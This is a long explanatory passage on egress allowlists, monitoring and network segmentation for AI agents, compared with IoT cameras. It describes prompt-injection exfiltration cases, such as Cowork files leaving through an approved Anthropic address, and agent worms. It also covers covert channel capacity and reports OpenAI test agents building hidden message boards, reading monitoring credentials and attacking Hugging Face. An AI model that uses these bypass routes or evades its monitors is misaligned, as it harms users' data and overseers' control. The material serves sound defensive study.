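A checkpoint also records the traffic it refuses. A refusal is stronger evidence of a compromise when harmless agents or devices rarely trigger refusals.

Suppose, for illustration, that an operator has 1,000 agent runs and 1,000 cameras, and that one in each group is compromised. The compromised run and camera both trigger refusals, as do 20% of harmless agent runs and 0.1% of harmless cameras.

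| | Agent runs | Cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised, with a refusal | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless, with a refusal | 999 × 0.2 ≈ 200 | 999 × 0.001 ≈ 1 |
| Share of alarms that are real | About 1 in 200 | About 1 in 2 |

The share of alarms that are real is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f), where p is the share of runs that are compromised, d is the chance that a compromised run sets off the alarm, and f is the chance that a harmless run does. When compromises are rare, this share depends mostly on f. At five minutes per alarm, the operator would need almost 17 hours to find the one real alarm among the agents, compared with about ten minutes for the cameras.

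The 20% figure is plausible. In the experiment by Davidovich and colleagues described earlier, about one run in four hit a refused connection under the strictest restrictions, even without an attacker.

An operator can make the alarm more useful by triggering it on fewer kinds of refusal. For example, a proxy that decrypts traffic can distinguish attempts to submit data from attempts to fetch a page, so the alarm could count only refused submissions. If only 1% of harmless runs tried to submit data to an unlisted site, about 1 alarm in 11 would be real. The improvement would be smaller in practice because some attacks would avoid that alarm.

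A narrow agent, such as one that processes invoices, could have a false-alarm rate close to the camera's without such refinement. Alarms are even more reliable in a test environment that should have no internet access, because a single outside connection is almost proof of a fault. But in the Irregular cases, a log of refused connections would have given no warning, because nothing was refusing them. The operator therefore also needs an alarm outside the sandbox for traffic that gets through.

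### What device monitoring has found

Research on cameras and similar devices suggests that their normal behaviour is regular enough to monitor. Hu and colleagues set up 49 devices in a laboratory arranged like a studio flat. On average, 98.5% of the traffic came from background activity, such as a device regularly contacting its maker's server, rather than from people using the devices.

To model that activity, they recorded five days of traffic while nobody touched the devices. They grouped the traffic by destination and protocol, then looked for repeating intervals in each group. They built separate models of the traffic that follows a user's action, such as switching on a light, and of the order in which devices tend to react to one another. With these models, a gateway can detect a missing or badly timed connection even when its destination is on the allowlist.

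In a later phase, 40 people used the laboratory's devices freely over 87 days. The system detected a moved camera, network outages and malfunctioning devices, which were all real changes but not attacks. An alarm from a camera is therefore good evidence of unusual behaviour but weaker evidence of a hijacking. The 0.1% in the example above may also be optimistic for systems that watch timing as well as destinations.

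Hamza and colleagues instead compared each device's traffic with its MUD profile to identify devices that had outdated firmware or might be compromised. How well this works depends on how tight the profile is. The profile for their TP-Link camera had precise rules for the local network, where the camera offers only a management page and a video stream. Its internet rules had to allow almost any address because, as explained earlier, the camera sends video directly to phones. Comparing the camera's traffic with this profile would reveal an unusual local connection but might miss an unusual internet connection.

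A general-purpose agent's traffic varies too much between tasks for this kind of profile, but an operator can still look for extreme traffic. In a UK AI Security Institute test that began on 25 July 2026, models had internet access by design, so contacting a new site was little evidence of a problem. Monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, after the activity had gone unnoticed for up to three days, and the institute contained it within about an hour.

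### Alarms that people misread or never receive

On 27 June 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious activity. Responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, but staff on duty decided that the test did not need to stop. A month earlier, another internal team had seen agents using the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports these details from OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI acknowledged that, in hindsight, some of the signs could have led to an earlier response.

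The staff's misjudgement is understandable, because agents under test often do odd things and the people who watch them learn to expect it. A rule agreed in advance would have helped more than better judgement on the night. For example, a sealed test could stop automatically after any unapproved internet access, and a person would then decide whether to restart it. Such a rule is practical where false alarms are rare. If it applied to every refused connection by an ordinary coding agent, it would stop about one run in five in the example above.

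Isolation can also hide signs of an attack from security teams. Many companies install endpoint detection software on staff computers to monitor programs for those signs. When security teams at these companies evaluated Claude Cowork, they found that the software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. The barrier that contains the agent also blocks the monitoring software, so the whole virtual machine appeared as a single opaque process.

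Anthropic lets administrators retrieve Cowork's event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. Codex can send logs of its tool calls and approval decisions to a company's own systems, though this is off by default. If a prompt injection causes an agent to send data through a service it is allowed to use, even a complete log will show only a successful, authorised request.

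A camera's owner generally can't install security software on it, so people have always monitored it from the router. A proxy outside a virtual machine can similarly monitor an agent running inside. It can report each new destination as the agent contacts it and, if it decrypts traffic, what the agent tried to do there. The agent must not be able to alter those reports or the systems that collect them. During the July incident, according to Axios, OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors.

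## What an allowlist stops and what still passes through it

A working allowlist stops every connection to a destination that isn't on it, whatever the reason for the connection. That makes it valuable against attacks the model has no basis for detecting. But many listed destinations offer far more functions than the operator had in mind, and an attacker can use the extra ones. A compromised agent can also do serious damage without any outside connection.

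### When the model sees nothing odd

In the February 2026 exercise described earlier, Claude sent out an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The model-level defences gave no protection because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic says a human contractor would have followed the same script. A filter that searches outgoing traffic for known secrets might also have missed the transfer, because the prompt had Claude encode the credentials first. Borders and Prakash point out in *Towards Quantification of Network-Based Information Leaks via HTTP* that such filters cannot recognise encrypted or disguised data.

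Either a file limit or an egress limit would have worked, but an operator has good reason to use both because they leave different gaps. A file limit protects only the files that somebody thought to protect, while an egress limit applies to all data but blocks it only from reaching unlisted destinations.

### Network rules compared with instructions in the prompt

That conclusion rests on how the limits work. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea by experiment. The agent ran on a small open model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, and had a tool for making web requests. In every run, the user asked the agent to summarize a web page. The agent's software fetched the page and put its title, description and text into the model's input, which also contained a made-up secret. The page contained instructions to send the secret to a server the researchers controlled.

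The researchers tested the instruction in four places on the page. They also varied whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether the instruction called for the secret in one request or in four pieces. They ran each combination 30 times, for a total of 480 runs.

The agent contacted the researchers' server in 423 of 480 attack runs, or 88%. In 95% of those 423, its answer to the user looked harmless, so a check on the answer alone would have missed the theft. In 120 runs with ordinary pages, the agent never contacted the server. When the page asked for the secret in pieces, each request looked more innocent, but the attack worked in only 185 of 240 runs, compared with 238 of 240 when the page asked for everything at once.

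The researchers then tested defences against the simplest version of the attack, with 30 runs for each.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send the secret | Runs in which the request got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction to ignore commands in web content | 67% | 67% |
| Tags that mark web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Both of these | 57% | 57% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |

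With the allowlist in place, the agent still obeyed the attacker every time, and nothing got out.

The researchers deliberately chose a server that was clearly off the list, so the 0% confirms that the filter worked but doesn't show how many real attackers would use only unlisted servers. The 88% doesn't apply to current products, because the model was small, its instructions were minimal and the secret was in plain view. The models described earlier resist injection far better. The contrast between the two kinds of defence is more likely to apply to current products, since a prompt-level defence depends on how well the model follows it.

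Lan and colleagues also tested filters that look for suspicious addresses or for secrets in the request. These filters let nothing out, but those results are harder to rely on. The address filter blocked any path containing the word "collect", which appeared in the test attack's own addresses. With the content filters, the agent attempted far fewer transfers, and a filter that only inspects finished requests can't cause that drop.

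Writing the allowlist into the model's instructions doesn't have the same effect as enforcing it in the network. In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) built an assistant for event tickets and gave seven models a prompt that listed the permitted addresses and told them to refuse all others. They then planted a customer review claiming that the list now included an internal address. Six models were never fooled, but Llama 3.3 fetched the forbidden address in all ten trials, up from six of ten without the list. A proxy enforcing the list would block that request even when an attacker has persuaded the model to make it.

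### How files left through an approved address

Two days after Anthropic released Claude Cowork as a research preview in January 2026, the security firm PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. Willison (2026) linked to it on 14 January, calling it a "creative workaround" for Cowork's allowlist.

In PromptArmor's demonstration, the user gave Cowork access to a folder of confidential property documents and uploaded a file from the internet that contained hidden instructions. When the user asked Claude to analyse the documents using that file, Claude followed the hidden instructions and uploaded a loan estimate to the attacker's account. The estimate contained financial figures and parts of social security numbers. Cowork never asked the user to approve anything.

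Cowork's virtual machine blocked nearly every outside address, but it had to allow Anthropic's own, because Cowork can't run without contacting its model. The service at that address also stores files for any Anthropic customer. The hidden instructions included a key to the attacker's Anthropic account, so the upload went to that account. Every part of the sandbox worked as designed, and the proxy forwarded the request because its destination was on the list.

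PromptArmor used Claude Haiku for the demonstration, but in another test Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model that resists injection better, also sent out customer records by the same route. According to PromptArmor, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the weakness in Claude's chat service before Cowork existed, and Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) dates the discovery to October 2025, but places the flaw in Claude Code.

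Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but as a result it now suggests treating each entry as a grant of capability, because an attacker who controls the agent can use every function available at that domain. Anthropic had allowed its own address so that Cowork could reach the model, which also allowed file uploads to any Anthropic account.

The fix is a new proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's service and forwards only requests that carry the session's own token. If an injection supplies another key, the proxy rejects the request. It also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere. The check has to happen on the user's side because, on Anthropic's servers, a Cowork request looks the same as any other customer's. The theft would look like a customer uploading a document to their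 own account. If an attacker takes over the virtual machine's operating system, a proxy inside the machine is probably more exposed than one outside it.

### What else an entry allows

Anthropic could write such a precise check because it runs the service and issues the tokens. Operators have less control over other companies' sites, and many of the sites an agent needs let anyone open an account.

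The clearest example of what an allowlist lets through is traffic to shared cloud hosts such as amazonaws.com, where an attacker can also rent space. PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex Securely Across Every Platform and Use Case* (2026) rates Codex's "Common dependencies" preset as high risk for this reason. Rehberger had shown that data could leave through one such host, azure.com, and PromptArmor reported in May 2026 that the route still worked. Attackers can also read a preset and expect many customers to use it.

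PromptArmor rates even a hand-written list as medium risk, because many ordinary services accept uploads from anyone with an account. The firm sells monitoring of AI products, so it has an interest in finding risks, but the Cowork case supports its reasoning. PromptArmor recommends keeping Codex's internet access off, or vetting a short list and creating a separate environment for each use.

An attacker can use a listed address to control an agent as well as to steal data. Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent* demonstrated that the same preset could let an attacker recruit Codex into a botnet, a group of hijacked machines controlled remotely. To do this, the attacker needs a permitted address through which they can send commands to the agent and receive data from it.

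Access to code-hosting sites is harder to narrow, because a coding agent needs to write to them. Anthropic warns in its documentation that allowing a domain as broad as github.com may let data out. Docker, whose software runs agents in small virtual machines, gives the same warning about content users post there. The standard "Balanced" setting in Docker's *Policies* still allows code hosts, package managers and container registries, because most coding agents would be of little use without them.

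Checking whose credential a request carries would stop the bug-fixing agent from uploading the company's code to an attacker's project. It wouldn't stop the agent from posting a secret in a public comment under its own account, where the attacker could read it. This wasn't a problem for Cowork's fix, because files in a user's own Anthropic account are private. On a public site, the operator also has to restrict where the agent can write. The branch check in Anthropic's Git proxy does this for code changes, but a proposed change to a public project is public as soon as the agent submits it. Some sites don't require an account. Borders and Prakash give Wikipedia as an example of a useful site that displays what strangers submit.

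Agents mostly download from package registries, but registries also accept uploads, and a rule that allows the whole site may cover both. An operator can run an internal copy of the registry that only serves downloads, which stops the agent from publishing anything. A malicious package that someone else has published can still get through, because an outgoing allowlist doesn't check what a permitted site sends back. The hostile bug report also gets through, because it comes from the code host that the coding agent is supposed to use.

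Data can also get past an allowlist through services that fetch pages for their users, such as translators, link previewers and some search tools. The agent sends an allowed service the address of a page, and the service's own computers contact that page. Only the connection to the service goes through the operator's proxy, so the allowlist never applies to the page. Because the address can contain data, the agent can pass information to an unlisted server without ever connecting to it. To block this, the operator has to turn off the fetching function or leave the whole service off the list. Anthropic's fix for Cowork turned off fetching by blocking the headers that would trigger it.

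An operator should therefore ask what a stranger with an account could do at each site on the allowlist. The stranger may be able to do almost nothing at a site that publishes a library's documentation and accepts no input, but could do nearly anything at a general cloud provider.

### The same weakness on a camera's list

Device allowlists have this problem too. *Operational Considerations for Use of DNS in Internet of Things (IoT) Devices* (Richardson and Pan, 2025), an internet standards document on writing MUD files, discusses storage services that keep every customer's files at a single hostname. The name suits an allowlist because it never changes, but a hijacked device allowed to reach it could connect to any customer's files, and might run up that customer's bills or even write to the files. MUD rules can't separate one customer from another because they specify only hostnames and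 ports.

Saidi, Matic and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Dive into the IoT Backend Ecosystem*, found that some companies that host device services, including Google, used the same hostname for all their customers, while many others included an identifier for the customer or service in the name. *Large-Scale Security Analysis of Real-World Backend Deployments Speaking IoT-Focused Protocols* (2024) identified the hosting company for 31,785 servers that used device protocols and found that about 79% of them were on Amazon's cloud.

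Even a separate hostname may not fully separate customers, because a home router filters by numeric address and several services can share an address. Saidi and colleagues found that the addresses Google used for encrypted web traffic from devices also served its other products. Richardson and Pan, like He and colleagues, recommend that makers use hostnames they control. Richardson and Pan would also prefer a different name for each function, so that an administrator can switch off one function without affecting the others. Neither step prevents services from sharing an address.

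A successful attack on a camera usually does less harm than one on an AI agent. A camera holds its footage, its owner's Wi-Fi password and a key to its maker's service. A coding agent may have a company's source code and credentials for several systems, and an office agent may have years of email. The attack on the agent is also easier to prepare. To use a shared host, an attacker must first take over the camera's software and make it send data somewhere its maker never intended. Cowork could already make web requests, so the attacker only had to supply instructions and a key.

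### How much a narrow channel can carry

Even if an operator blocks uploads and free text, so that the agent can only choose from a fixed set of requests, the choice still carries information. If the agent can make any of four requests, an observer who sees which one it made can learn at most 2 bits, because log₂(4) = 2. *NIFuzz* (2025), a paper on measuring leaks in software, calculates a channel's capacity the same way, from the number of distinct outputs an observer can see.

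With M permitted forms and n requests, there are Mⁿ possible sequences. The choice among them carries at most

log₂(Mⁿ) = n × log₂(M) bits.

If M = 1,024 and n = 100, each request carries up to 10 bits, and all 100 carry up to 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes. A typical encryption key has 256 bits, so sending one takes 26 requests. A one-gigabyte database has 8 billion bits, so sending it takes 800 million requests, or almost 22,000 years at 100 a day.

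The table extends the example to other kinds of request.

| What each request may contain | Bits per request, at most | Requests for a 256-bit key | Requests for a 1 GB database |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 32 fixed addresses | 5 | 52 | 1.6 billion |
| One of 1,024 fixed addresses | 10 | 26 | 800 million |
| 100 characters of free text, from 64 symbols | 600 | 1 | 13.3 million |
| A 1 MB file | 8 million | 1 | 1,000 |

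The number of requests matters more than the number of fixed addresses. Cutting the addresses from 1,024 to 32 only halves the leak and makes the list much less useful to the agent. Halving the number of requests also halves the leak. Removing free text reduces the leak far more than either, because even a short text field allows an enormous number of different requests.

These figures are worst cases because they assume that the attacker can see every request and has agreed on a code with the agent in advance. An attacker who can't see a documentation site's logs learns little from the agent's choice of pages there.

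### Narrow requests and rate limits

Borders and Prakash measured how much information could leak through ordinary web browsing. They discounted everything in a request that an observer could have predicted, such as repeated headers and addresses that appeared as links on the previous page. For a choice among n links, they counted log₂(n) bits. Across six half-hour browsing sessions, the remainder was 94% to 99.7% smaller than the raw traffic. Reading blogs left the least, 351 bytes over 191 requests, which is still enough for ten 256-bit keys.

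The same approach could let the coding agent fetch an error log linked in a bug report, even though nobody can list the log's address in advance. Before the model reads the report, the proxy could extract the links and allow each exact address once. With three links, the agent could fetch none, one, two or all three, in any order. That gives 1 + 3 + 6 + 6 = 16 possibilities, so each report could leak 4 bits, and stealing a 256-bit key would take at least 64 reports. The operator would also have to limit the number of links, because a report with 20 links could leak about 63 bits, and five such reports would be enough to leak the key.

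The proxy has to match whole addresses for this to work, so it must decrypt encrypted traffic. OpenAI lets Codex users restrict an agent to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, the methods that ordinarily fetch data or ask about it. This blocks normal uploads, but a GET request can carry data in the address it requests, and the agent in *Silent Egress* sent out its secret this way. A method rule therefore reduces M substantially only when the operator also fixes the paths.

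A rate limit reduces n and is most useful against bulk theft, since a legitimate task rarely needs hundreds of millions of requests. Lan and colleagues suggest limiting each session and monitoring for related requests. A session limit alone resets too easily. At ten requests per session and 10 bits per request, the whole 256-bit key would leak in three sessions, so the operator should also keep a running total for the whole deployment. That total can leave out downloads from an internal registry whose logs the attacker can't see. Otherwise, a large software installation would use up the allowance within minutes.

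### What the bound leaves out

The bound counts only the choice of request. An agent can also convey information by timing its requests, a channel Borders and Prakash did not measure. If an observer can distinguish 16 delays, each request carries another 4 bits, and the total for 100 requests rises from 1,000 to 1,400 bits. A proxy could remove most of this timing information by sending requests on a fixed schedule, but the agent would then spend much of its time waiting.

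Free-text fields are a larger gap because many agents need them. An email, a comment on a bug report or a proposed code change has far more than enough room for a key. No realistic limit on the number of emails would stop a key from leaking in one of them. Rules for such messages therefore have to consider where the data came from, which a later section covers.

Compression also lets a small number of bits hold more text. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) note in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that common compression reduces most text to about a third of its size, while methods based on language models reduce it to about a tenth. At that rate, 1,000 bits would hold about 1,250 characters of ordinary English, or 200 words, which could cover the main terms of a confidential offer. A random key doesn't compress, but it is already short.

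Detection has trouble with small leaks too. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) considers a server that runs a language model and hides stolen data in its answers, which the operator can't block because answering is the server's job. The paper's method failed to detect some attacks within 250 responses when they hid only a few hundredths of a bit per token (a word or part of a word). The paper concludes that such a low rate could hinder the theft of a whole model but not of small secrets. At 0.03 bits per token, a 256-bit key would fit into about 8,500 tokens.

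Small secrets therefore need protection other than a rate limit. The safest approach is to keep them away from the agent, as OpenAI does by removing secrets before Codex's cloud agent starts work. If the agent must hold a credential, it can be set to expire quickly. If the agent is limited to ten requests an hour and each request leaks 10 bits, a 256-bit token would take more than two and a half hours to leak, so a token that lasts an hour would expire first.

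### Harm that sends nothing out

An attacker doesn't need an outbound connection to destroy files. Anthropic acknowledges that a compromised Claude could damage anything in the folder that a Cowork user has shared with it. Cowork therefore offers three levels of file access: read-only, read and write, and read and write without deletion. The last protects against deletion, but an agent that can write to a spreadsheet can presumably still fill it with wrong numbers. Backups that the agent can't reach would help with both problems.

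Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested an attack in which the harmful connection stayed inside one machine. Their ticket assistant ran on the same server as an administrative service that accepted connections only from that server. An outside attacker couldn't contact the service directly but could ask the assistant to. Without the hardened prompt, five of the seven models carried out a request to change or delete records in all ten trials, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 refused every time. All ten trials took place in a single conversation, so they are weaker evidence than ten separate attempts would be.

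An allowlist would have stopped this attack only if it covered internal addresses as well as internet traffic. The assistant had no reason to contact the administrative service, so the service would not have been on the list. The assistant's only tool sent GET requests, which are meant for fetching data, but the records were still deleted because the service carried out a deletion whenever someone opened the right address. An operator who restricts an agent to GET should check that the permitted sites use it only for reading.

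The coding agent can do its worst damage through its normal work. If a prompt injection causes it to add a hidden flaw to its fix, neither the allowlist nor the Git proxy would block the change. A branch rule at least keeps the change out of the main code until someone accepts it, which gives reviewers and tests a chance to catch the flaw. If they don't, the company will eventually run the code on its own servers, where the agent's sandbox no longer applies and the code can contact whatever those servers can. A separate allowlist for those servers would limit what the flaw could send out, but not what it could do to the data stored there.

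## Separating agents from internal systems and from one another

An allowlist at the edge of a company's network has no effect on traffic between machines inside it. A hijacked camera could attack a laptop in the next room, and a compromised agent could probe the payroll system, without either connection reaching the allowlist. Segmentation limits such connections by adding barriers inside the network. These barriers work on agents' connections too, but agents also read text written by other agents, and that text can carry a prompt injection across a barrier.

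### How device networks are divided

On an ordinary home network, a camera and a laptop can exchange traffic directly. The router's internet rules don't apply to this traffic, because it usually goes through a switch or Wi-Fi access point that doesn't filter it.

The usual remedy is a virtual local area network (VLAN), which makes one set of cables and access points behave like several separate networks. An administrator can put the cameras on one VLAN and the laptops on another. Traffic between them must then pass through the router, which can let a laptop open a camera's video stream but block the camera from opening a connection to the laptop.

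Devices on the same VLAN can still attack each other, as they can in the untrusted part of an IoT Sentinel network. On Wi-Fi, client isolation prevents much of this because the access point blocks traffic between the devices connected to it. Rules for each device are more precise and can, for example, let a light bulb communicate with its maker's hub but with nothing else nearby.

These barriers sometimes block connections the owner wants. A phone often finds a wireless speaker by sending a message to every machine on its local network, and routers don't normally forward such messages to another VLAN. If the phone and speaker are on different VLANs, the owner has to make an exception or do without the speaker.

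### Dividing the systems around an agent

For agents, the equivalent starts with running each one in a separate container or virtual machine. Containers on the same computer share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so a kernel flaw could let a compromised agent escape its container and get into the others. Each virtual machine has its own kernel. According to Anthropic's deployment guide, Firecracker, a program for running small virtual machines, can start one in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory. That overhead is low enough for an operator to give every agent its own virtual machine.

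On rented cloud servers, Anthropic suggests putting agents in a private subnet, a range of addresses with no route to the internet, and setting the provider's firewall to block all outgoing traffic except to the proxy. Operators should also block the provider's metadata service, as OpenShell does, because it can give out the credentials of the agent's cloud account. Anthropic also advises giving that account as few permissions as possible, which limits the damage if the block fails.

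Tool servers belong in their own network zone because they may run third-party code and often hold credentials that the agent should never see. Each agent should be able to contact only the tool servers it uses, and each tool server only the system it was written for. If all the tool servers run on one machine with all their credentials, a flaw in one exposes every system they connect to.

*Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026), which examines agents that search for security flaws, also assumes that a determined attacker will eventually run code in the working agent's environment. It divides the rest of the system so that the attacker can't go on to take over the host computer.

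### Counting what one compromised agent can reach

Suppose a company runs three agents. A support agent answers customers' emails, a coding agent fixes bugs, and an invoice agent pays suppliers. The company has six internal systems, shown here in lower case.

```
mailbox --- SUPPORT AGENT --- ticket store
                                   :
                                   :
code repository --- CODING AGENT --- build server

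accounting system --- INVOICE AGENT --- supplier records
```

The dashed lines are connections that the firewall allows after segmentation. The dotted line is a connection that the company later adds between the coding agent and the ticket store.

On a flat network, which has no internal barriers, every agent can contact every system, which makes 3 × 6 = 18 connections. A compromised support agent can contact all six systems and both of the other agents. Even if it has no password for the accounting system, it can look for flaws there or try stolen credentials. Segmentation leaves six connections, two for each agent, and none between agents.

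The company then lets the coding agent read customers' tickets and add notes to them, so staff no longer have to copy bug reports across by hand. The support agent still connects directly to only two systems. But a hostile email can now cause the support agent to write instructions into a ticket, and the coding agent may read the ticket and follow them in the code repository and on the build server.

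| Compromised agent | Systems within reach, flat network | After segmentation | After two agents share the ticket store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Coding | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Invoice | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The attack breaks no network rule, because the firewall controls which machines may open connections to which others, and the attack travels in text, from whoever writes it to whoever reads it next. To find an agent's full reach, an administrator has to draw an arrow from each agent to every store it can write to, and from each store to every agent that reads it, and then follow the arrows. If ten agents each have two systems of their own and all share one store, compromising any one agent could affect all 21 systems.

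An indirect path is less reliable for an attacker than a direct one, because the second agent has to fall for the injection. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists the conditions for an attack to spread through agents' memory: the memory must accept the text, an agent must later retrieve it, and that agent must have enough authority to do harm. The same conditions apply to the ticket store, and removing any of them blocks the path. For example, the company could let the coding agent set a ticket's status from a fixed list but write nothing else to the store. The coding agent could then no longer pass instructions to the support agent, and its count would fall from four to three.

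The path in the other direction is harder to close because a useful bug report needs free text. Zha and Wang (2026) found in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* that reading shared data can be more dangerous than writing it when a language model does the reading, although security rules for such data usually focus on who can write.

### Shared content in practice

Anthropic ran into this problem while investigating its February exercise, in which a pasted prompt made Claude send out cloud credentials. Staff posted the working prompt in the company's internal Slack to discuss it, and someone then pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. According to Anthropic, the team added a canary string, a distinctive marker, to the thread to detect whether anything picked up the prompt. A network rule could have blocked those agents from Slack entirely, but it couldn't have blocked only that thread.

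A shared store did far more damage at OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents were supposed to stay isolated from one another in most of the company's training and testing. But many could use the same internal store of software packages, with the same credential. On 12 May 2026, an agent that couldn't get a file it needed left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began writing their own. According to OpenAI's technical report, they built this message board without exploiting any vulnerability.

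OpenAI took the store offline on 5 July, after agents seized control of it and overloaded it. Rebuilding it wiped the messages. By 8 July, agents had started a new board by writing messages in the names of folders. The research institute METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). These messages influenced what agents did even though no outside attacker wrote them, and OpenAI found that agents didn't consistently distrust goals that other agents passed on.

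An agent that only installs packages doesn't need to write to a package store, so read-only access would have been a better rule. The folder names show that operators must check thoroughly that "read-only" access doesn't allow writes. OpenAI has since stopped giving new research workloads the shared credential. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network isolation, and is isolating, restricting or replacing the services those machines share.

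### How far injected instructions spread

In 2026, several research groups measured how well hostile instructions pass from agent to agent. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs continuously and can join group chats. In a sealed test network, one agent already carried the instructions. A trial succeeded if a second agent saved them in its start-up file, carried them out after a restart and passed them on in a later conversation. This happened in 63% of 2,250 trials. The success rate ranged from 40% to 84% across the five models tested.

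The instructions spread farthest inside an add-on from a public marketplace, because every agent then installed an identical copy. They spread an average of 4.8 hops out of a possible five. When each agent had to write the instructions out again, the wording drifted and the average was three hops.

Zhang and colleagues estimate how fast an outbreak would grow using k, the number of agents each compromised agent contacts per round, and p, the chance that an attempt succeeds. While nearly all contacts are uncompromised, each compromised agent compromises k × p others per round. Even with the most resistant model, for which p is 0.4, an agent with five contacts compromises two others per round. Better training lowers p and segmentation lowers k, but having fewer contacts may only slow the outbreak, because a compromised agent keeps spreading the instructions until someone cleans it. In the researchers'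 projections for the average success rate of 63%, an outbreak died out when each agent had one contact per round and operators cleaned half of the compromised agents every round, but it persisted with two contacts and the same cleaning. The researchers expect real outbreaks to be slower, partly because people in a chat may notice strange requests.

In the same experiments, 70% of agents still passed the instructions on when they were prevented from running the harmful commands. Running all of an agent's tools in a sandbox reduced the success rate to zero, because the sandbox discarded any change to the start-up file. Sandboxed agents might still pass instructions on within a single conversation, which the test didn't count. None of the 82 OpenClaw configuration files that the researchers could find and read on GitHub had the sandbox turned on.

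Assistants can infect each other without exchanging messages. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated 36 workplaces and social groups in which 3 to 12 people each had their own assistant with a private memory. The assistants could influence each other only through documents their users shared. Each simulation began with one poisoned document. On average, the attacker's goal ended up in the memories of 38% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna and 98% of those running DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Clearing an infected assistant's memory wouldn't end an outbreak, because the infected documents stay in circulation. In one larger simulation, a single document accounted for 22 of 30 infections.

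That attack relied on each assistant sending its new documents to the attacker's server, which inserted a fresh copy of the instructions. An allowlist on outgoing traffic would block this step. The assistants would then have to reproduce the instructions without the server, and the copies get worse with every hop. The allowlist can therefore also slow the attack's spread between agents inside a company.

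These success rates apply to a persistent attacker. The researchers needed 4,002 development runs to find an attack that spread between Luna assistants, and they gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 because of the cost. Spread was weaker in other tests. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah et al., 2026) connected agents in pairs and let them keep only their files between sessions. In one of its examples, the infection rate at the third hop was about 16%.

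### Stopping only the agents that read the bad text

Shutting down a compromised agent doesn't stop other agents from acting on output they have already read. Shutting down every agent does, but it also stops the work of unaffected agents. Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, built a system that records what each agent has read, so that after an alarm it can pause only the agents that the bad data has reached.

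One of the test settings was a smart home. A planning agent wrote a schedule with a corrupted entry. An assistant read the schedule and controlled a desk lamp, while a separate automation agent controlled two other devices and did not read the schedule. The alarm came 15 seconds after the assistant started work.

| Response to the alarm | Wrong lamp commands that still got through | Automation commands that still worked |
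|---|---|---|
| Block the planner's output | 13 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 0 |
| Pause only what the bad data reached | 0 | 10 |

The assistant itself gave no correct answers after the late alarm under any of these responses, because the error was already in its memory. Airlock can raise an alarm when an agent exceeds its permissions or resource limits, but it relies on other detectors to detect bad content. It also works only if every message and file passes through software that records it. Zhan and colleagues did not design it for agents that adapt to evade it. OpenAI's agents, which found two ways to leave messages in a package store, would have been a hard test for it.

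### Agents that connect segments by design

The company in the example connected two segments by accident, but people often do so deliberately when they deploy an agent. They give an assistant access to email, code and a customer database because they want it to carry information between them. Even if the network blocks every direct connection among those three systems, the agent has a permitted connection to each, so a hostile email can still lead the agent to change the code or copy the database.

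An agent with access to n systems creates a possible path between every pair of them, which makes n(n − 1)/2 paths. Ten systems make 45 pairs, and connecting an eleventh adds ten more, although the user may see only one new connection to approve. Such paths also exist between applications on a single computer, where *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes compromised assistants using their operating-system permissions to control other applications.

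Among IoT devices, the closest equivalent to an agent is a smart-home hub. An attacker who hijacks one may be able to control every lock, light and camera connected to it. But the hub's software accepts only a fixed set of messages from each device, so an uncompromised camera sending normal video can't make it unlock the front door. An agent, by contrast, can turn almost any text it reads into an action on any system it can use.

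### Separating agents by function

If an agent will always connect the systems it can use, its operator can still choose which systems to combine. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker needs all three to steal data by prompt injection, but a single tool can provide them. For example, GitHub's official tool server could read public bug reports, read private code, and publish proposed changes, and researchers used it to leak private data.

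Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session: it processes untrusted input, it can access private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. The third property is broader than Willison's, so the rule also covers an injection that deletes files without sending anything out. An agent that needs all three should run under human supervision or another reliable check.

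| Property that Meta restricts | Example agent | How |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Coding agent inside a company | It reads only text from authors the company trusts |
| Private data and sensitive systems | Web research assistant | Its browser has none of the user's logins |
| Changing things and communicating | Travel assistant | A person confirms each booking, and the agent can't visit addresses it made up |

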